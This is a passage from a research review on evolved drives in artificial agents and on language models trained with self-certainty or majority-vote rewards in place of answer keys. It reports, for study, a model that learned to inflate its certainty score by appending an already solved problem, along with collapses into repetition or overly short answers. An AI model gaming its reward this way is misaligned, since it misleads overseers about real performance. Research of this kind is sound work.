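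Over 30 runs on each of four maps, agents that combined evolution with self-teaching did best on every map. On the easiest map, they averaged about 40 units of energy more than agents with evolution alone. On the two hardest maps, agents with evolution alone ate nothing, so selection had no successful agents to favor. Agents that only taught themselves averaged close to zero on every map because they ate about as much poison as food. The comparison may be unfair to evolution. Le used a small population, and each mutation changed a connection by at most 0.05, although the starting connections were typically about 1 in size. With a larger population and larger mutations, some agents might have found food.

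An agent can learn something different from what the outer loop selects for. In another experiment that Nolfi and Floreano describe, agents evolved to find food but learned only to predict what they would sense next. The learners still found more food than agents that didn't learn. Nolfi and his co-workers argue that evolution favours starting networks in which learning to predict better also makes an agent better at finding food.

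Inman Harvey's alternative explanation was that mutations damage a good network and any further training tends to repair it. Nolfi tested this by taking agents that had evolved without learning and training them on prediction for the first time. If Harvey were right, the training should have repaired their mutation damage too, but it made them worse at finding food. This supports the view that the starting network and the learning had evolved to fit each other.

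The Baldwin effect doesn't always make a learned behaviour fully innate. A young agent that has to learn performs badly at first, may injure itself and may learn the wrong thing. Selection for innate behaviour is strong when these problems are serious, and weaker when agents learn quickly. The agents that learned prediction reached their best performance very early in life, and they never fully lost the need to learn.

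When a behaviour becomes innate, selection can also stop preserving a good drive, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding. Once an agent inherits an action network that already produces good behaviour, a faulty evaluation network does little harm, so selection no longer corrects it.

### One result per lifetime

The outer loop in these experiments gets only one number from each life, as in the system that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose. One of Le's runs covered 2,000 lives and 10 million steps of experience, but selection used only 2,000 numbers. Nolfi and Floreano see inherited teaching signals as a way around this limit, because these signals let an agent use the rest of its experience. Evolution then has to find only the rule that turns sensations into corrections.

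The outer loop also doesn't test what happens after a robot's lifetime ends. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag found that robots with self-teaching networks can become unpredictable when they run for longer than the lifetimes in which they evolved, because their connections keep changing in ways that selection never tested. As an alternative, Godzik and colleagues had the second network predict the robot's next sensor readings, so that the actual readings could be used to correct it.

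### When the world changes

An inherited drive reflects the world in which it evolved. When conditions change, an agent can find other ways to satisfy the drive, but it can't decide that the drive has become harmful. Shielding makes this worse, because a drive can decay unnoticed while the innate behaviour works, then matter again when that behaviour stops working.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) lets drives change faster than mutation alone would allow. This Oxford study simulated creatures called Ents, which ate plants and one another and could trade objects. An Ent's reward had several components. For each component, the Ent inherited from its mother a coefficient that set how rewarding the component was and an expectation of how much reward it would bring over time. When the Ent became a mother, it passed on new values of both, revised based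 on its own experience.

The population gave up a behaviour that its original rewards had encouraged but that threatened its survival. It also did more of a beneficial one and responded suitably to new kinds of object, without anyone adjusting the rewards. Genes don't normally carry a parent's experience in this way, so the nearest natural parallel is culture. A weakness of the method is that an Ent revises its rewards by comparing them with expected rewards, and neither measures survival. Selection still has to remove families whose drives have drifted for the worse, and Bailey doesn't claim that the process will always find the best drives.

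### Does the outer loop bring external reward back?

In many of these experiments, a person still had to decide what counted as success. Le counted the food each agent had eaten, Nolfi and Parisi selected robots for reaching a target, and Singh and colleagues chose a fitness function. The learner never received these scores, so its learning meets the weak condition that no outside party scores it along the way. But the designer still scored whole lifetimes instead of single steps, and also had to build a world in which many lifetimes could run.

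However, an outer loop can work without a score. Strannegård, Xu and colleagues note in *Evolution and Learning in Artificial Ecosystems* (2018) that no one needs to write a fitness function if reproduction depends on events in the world, such as which animals meet. Their artificial animals inherit reflexes and bodily needs, and learn from how well their actions satisfy those needs. Ackley and Littman's world works similarly. In the 2026 reconstruction, an agent needs at least 60 units of energy to reproduce, and uses 50 of them when it does. This rule affects which drives evolve, but nobody ranks the agents or writes the internal reward they learn from.

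Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute removed the internal reward as well. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, they simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents on a grid of about a million cells. Each agent needed water, energy and a material called biomass, and could reproduce once it had collected enough. It had a small neural network with no memory, whose connections never changed during the agent's life. "The only way an agent changes is through mutation", says Aaron Walsman, who led the study, in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026).

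On a map with sea on one side and land on the other, agents that strayed inland often died of thirst, and their biomass stayed where they fell. In one run where agents had no compass, nearly all the biomass gradually ended up out of reach, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a run where agents had a compass, some began to walk inland, eat and return to the water at around step 150,000. They had cleared the land of biomass by step 200,000, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps. This behaviour appeared in every run with compass-equipped agents on maps of 256 by 256 cells or more. On smaller maps it appeared less reliably, and populations died out more often.

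These agents show that useful behaviour can evolve without drives, rewards or labels. But individual agents learn nothing, so their foraging is pure instinct, and the population needed over 100,000 steps to adapt to a problem that a learner might solve in one lifetime. An agent can adapt within its lifetime even if its connections stay fixed. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes agents that also evolved without rewards and kept the same connections for life, but changed their behaviour according to how much food and how many other agents were nearby.

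Without a score, nobody can choose which behaviours evolve. This suited Bejjani and colleagues, who wanted to see which behaviours would appear. A manufacturer that wanted robots to fetch cups would have to make the robots' survival depend on fetching cups, which would reintroduce a score.

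## Can a language model improve on internal signals alone?

A language model gets its starting point from human text rather than from evolution. Once it has learned to predict that text, developers usually train it further on problems with an answer key. The model makes several attempts at a maths problem, a program compares each final answer with the key, and correct attempts receive a reward of 1. Since 2025 researchers have tried replacing the key with a fixed rule that scores the attempts using only the model's own output. These experiments address the weak version of the question about innate drives, for a learner already trained on a large amount of text.

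Most of the experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Methods without an answer key keep this step and change only the source of $r_i$.

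### Rewarding confidence

Certainty-based methods reward the model for being sure of what it writes. The best known is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Its reward, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's word probabilities and a uniform spread:

$$r = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \ln\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

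$T$ is the number of words in the attempt, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_t(j)$ is the probability that the model gave to word $j$ at position $t$. (Real models use tokens, which can be parts of words.) With a vocabulary of only four words, one position would score as follows:

| Probabilities of the four words | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
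| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the likely word is right. Zhao and colleagues chose it because models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar or difficult problems, so confidence often correlates with correctness.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 maths problems and compared four versions of it (percentages correct):

| Source of the reward | MATH500 (competition maths) | GSM8K (school maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
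|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

Training with self-certainty worked nearly as well as training with the answer key on maths and clearly better on programming, which was not part of the training. One possible reason is that self-certainty scores every word of an attempt, while the answer key scores only the final answer.

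### Rewarding agreement

Agreement-based methods reward whichever answer most attempts give. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, uses

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if attempt } i \text{ gives the most common answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight attempts give 7, 7, 7, 9, 4, 15, 20 and 3. The vote picks 7, so three attempts wrongly get a reward. The other five get 0, as they would have with the answer key. This helps explain why 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct at the start of training on AIME 2024, a difficult American competition, even though the vote picked the right answer to only 37 per cent of the problems.

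Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test problems themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved less on AIME, from 4.6 to 10.0, and Mistral-Nemo dropped from 0.8 to 0.

### What the early gains consist of

Some of the improvement is in how models present their answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with certainty-based rewards and found that accuracy rose for about 20 steps, mainly because the models got better at following instructions, such as how to format an answer. Accuracy then usually declined, sometimes below its starting level. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became rarer. Models already trained to follow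 instructions gained little.

TTRL's results may include a similar effect. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average length of one model's responses fell from 2,339 tokens before training to 624 after. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so some of the responses before training probably hit it before reaching an answer.

Weak models can fail completely. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) showed this in November 2025 in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, which compares four sizes of Qwen2.5. Their scores on MATH-500 were:

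| Parameters | Before | Answer key | Intuitor | TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

The smallest model often produced no correct attempt, so the vote could only select a wrong answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started with an even lower score, 3.8, but improved greatly. It already scored 55 per cent on GSM8K, so its low starting score probably reflected trouble presenting answers rather than an inability to reason.

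Intuitor's results also vary between laboratories. Roy and colleagues found that it cut the 3-billion model's GSM8K score from 73.3 to 26.6, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported a rise. With agreement-based rewards, Roy and colleagues rescued the smallest model by starting with easy problems and skipping any on which no two attempts agreed. It reached 32.8 on MATH-500. But sorting the problems by difficulty brings in outside information.

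A model's pretraining data matters as much as its size. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that rewards of this kind produced lasting improvement in Qwen models on maths and science, which their pretraining had covered well, but not on graph puzzles. Llama models didn't benefit in any of the three areas until the researchers trained one on written-out reasoning. More pretraining on maths text strengthened the effect.

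### Longer training ends in collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues tested this in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (March 2026). RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as an answer key. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. With the majority vote as its reward, the model at first did as well as one trained with the answer key. Then its internal reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They tried five internal rewards with many settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

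The form of the collapse depended on the reward. A reward that multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an attempt favours short attempts, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The collapse was slowest with self-certainty and majority voting. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found the same rise and fall with four certainty-based rewards in programming.

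Over 600 steps, the model avoided the collapse when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but not on 512 or more. He and colleagues therefore consider TTRL's original use, adapting a model to a small set of test problems, fairly safe. The exact limits come from one small model, though, and may differ for larger ones. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, so a short run without the key can help developers choose which model to train.

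### Why the same score helps and harms

He and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by sharpening, meaning that the reward strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer in round $k$. If each round of training ran to completion, the probability would become

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises large changes to the model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right one 30 per cent of the time, and various others otherwise. With $e^{1/\beta} = 3$:

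| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The same arithmetic would make the model more accurate if the 40 per cent answer were correct. Each round of real training moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained the model on single problems with a certainty-based reward, it ended with its original preference, right or wrong, in 22 of 25 cases.

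Taking more votes doesn't help when the model favours a wrong answer. If a problem has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40 per cent of the time, the majority answer is wrong 65 per cent of the time with 3 attempts, about 87 per cent with 31 and about 98 per cent with 101. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a model generally can't detect such an error without outside supervision, because a strong wrong majority looks just like a strong right one.

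Sharpening alone doesn't explain why TTRL can beat the model's own original votes. On one set of competition problems, a single attempt after training was over 20 percentage points more accurate than a vote of 16 attempts before training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trace this to all problems sharing the same parameters. A training step combines corrections from a batch of problems, and a problem's own correction accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. If 100 errors, each of size 1, point in unrelated directions, their sum has a size of only about 10, while 100 useful corrections of the same size that point the same way add up to 100.

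Wilson and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely the overall correction under different rewards matched the one from the answer key. A value of 1 means the same direction, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly higher:

| Reward | Match with the answer key |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| Answer key with 20% of rewards reversed at random | 1.01 |
| Answer key with 20% of rewards reversed according to length | 0.29 |
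| Intuitor | 0.90 |

Random mistakes do little harm compared with mistakes that follow a common rule. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems that it never trained on. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66. Training with the answer key still worked better. On all 500 test problems, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority-vote training and to 84.5 per cent with answer-key training.

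Ding (2026) offers an explanation, in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, of why the errors eventually stop cancelling. Training makes the model settle on an answer to each problem, but it also amplifies any bias that affects all problems, such as a liking for a particular number. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to settle and the bias has longer to grow. In Ding's mathematical model, collapse begins at about

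$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial bias, $\lambda$ is how strongly the problems share it, and $G$ is larger when the model is less sure of its answers. For a model that gives its preferred answer 62 per cent of the time, $G$ is about 0.5. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is about 900 problems, and doubling $\lambda$ lowers it to about 225. Beyond the limit, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

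Simulations matched the formula. In a small neural network, removing the shared bias prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, but the theory underestimated how often the network would collapse. Ding also tried rewarding varied answers. This suppressed the simplest shared bias, but the network collapsed in another way and lost accuracy.

### How far the comparison with instinct holds

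Self-certainty and majority agreement are internal rewards that resemble innate drives, because designers fix the rule before this stage of training and the model computes the score itself. In Intuitor, the rule stays fixed, but the scores it produces can shift because the model's probabilities change as it learns. Zhao and colleagues also tested a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, which is closer to an instinct. With the frozen scorer, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer changed along with the model.

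The larger difference is that self-certainty depends only on the model's own predictions, so it can't reveal a confident mistake. A robot's battery gauge falls whether or not its world model predicts it, and its bumper registers a wall even when the world model confidently predicted open space. Self-certainty is closer to the drive to avoid surprise, and the models that fell into repetition did something like the robot that avoids surprise by staying in a dark cupboard. A curious robot can test a wrong prediction by acting, but a language model that answers a maths problem usually gets no outside feedback.

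People also supplied much of what made the training work. They wrote the text from which the model learned to reason, chose problems with short answers that a program could compare, and decided when to stop training. The early gains therefore show that a fixed internal score can bring out abilities a model already has, but not that it can produce new ones.

A model's own checks can still help it improve if checking a solution is easier than finding one. He et al. trained models on a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had the same models judge whether each solution was correct. This worked much better than rewarding certainty, and accuracy kept improving. They class the method as external because arithmetic determines whether a solution is correct, although the models did the judging.

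Other researchers add a source that doesn't share the model's mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes each round, and uses an outside tool to check the answers so that the correct one can win. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) takes the reward from a model in a different family. This should help with errors that only one of the models makes, but less with errors both learned from similar text.
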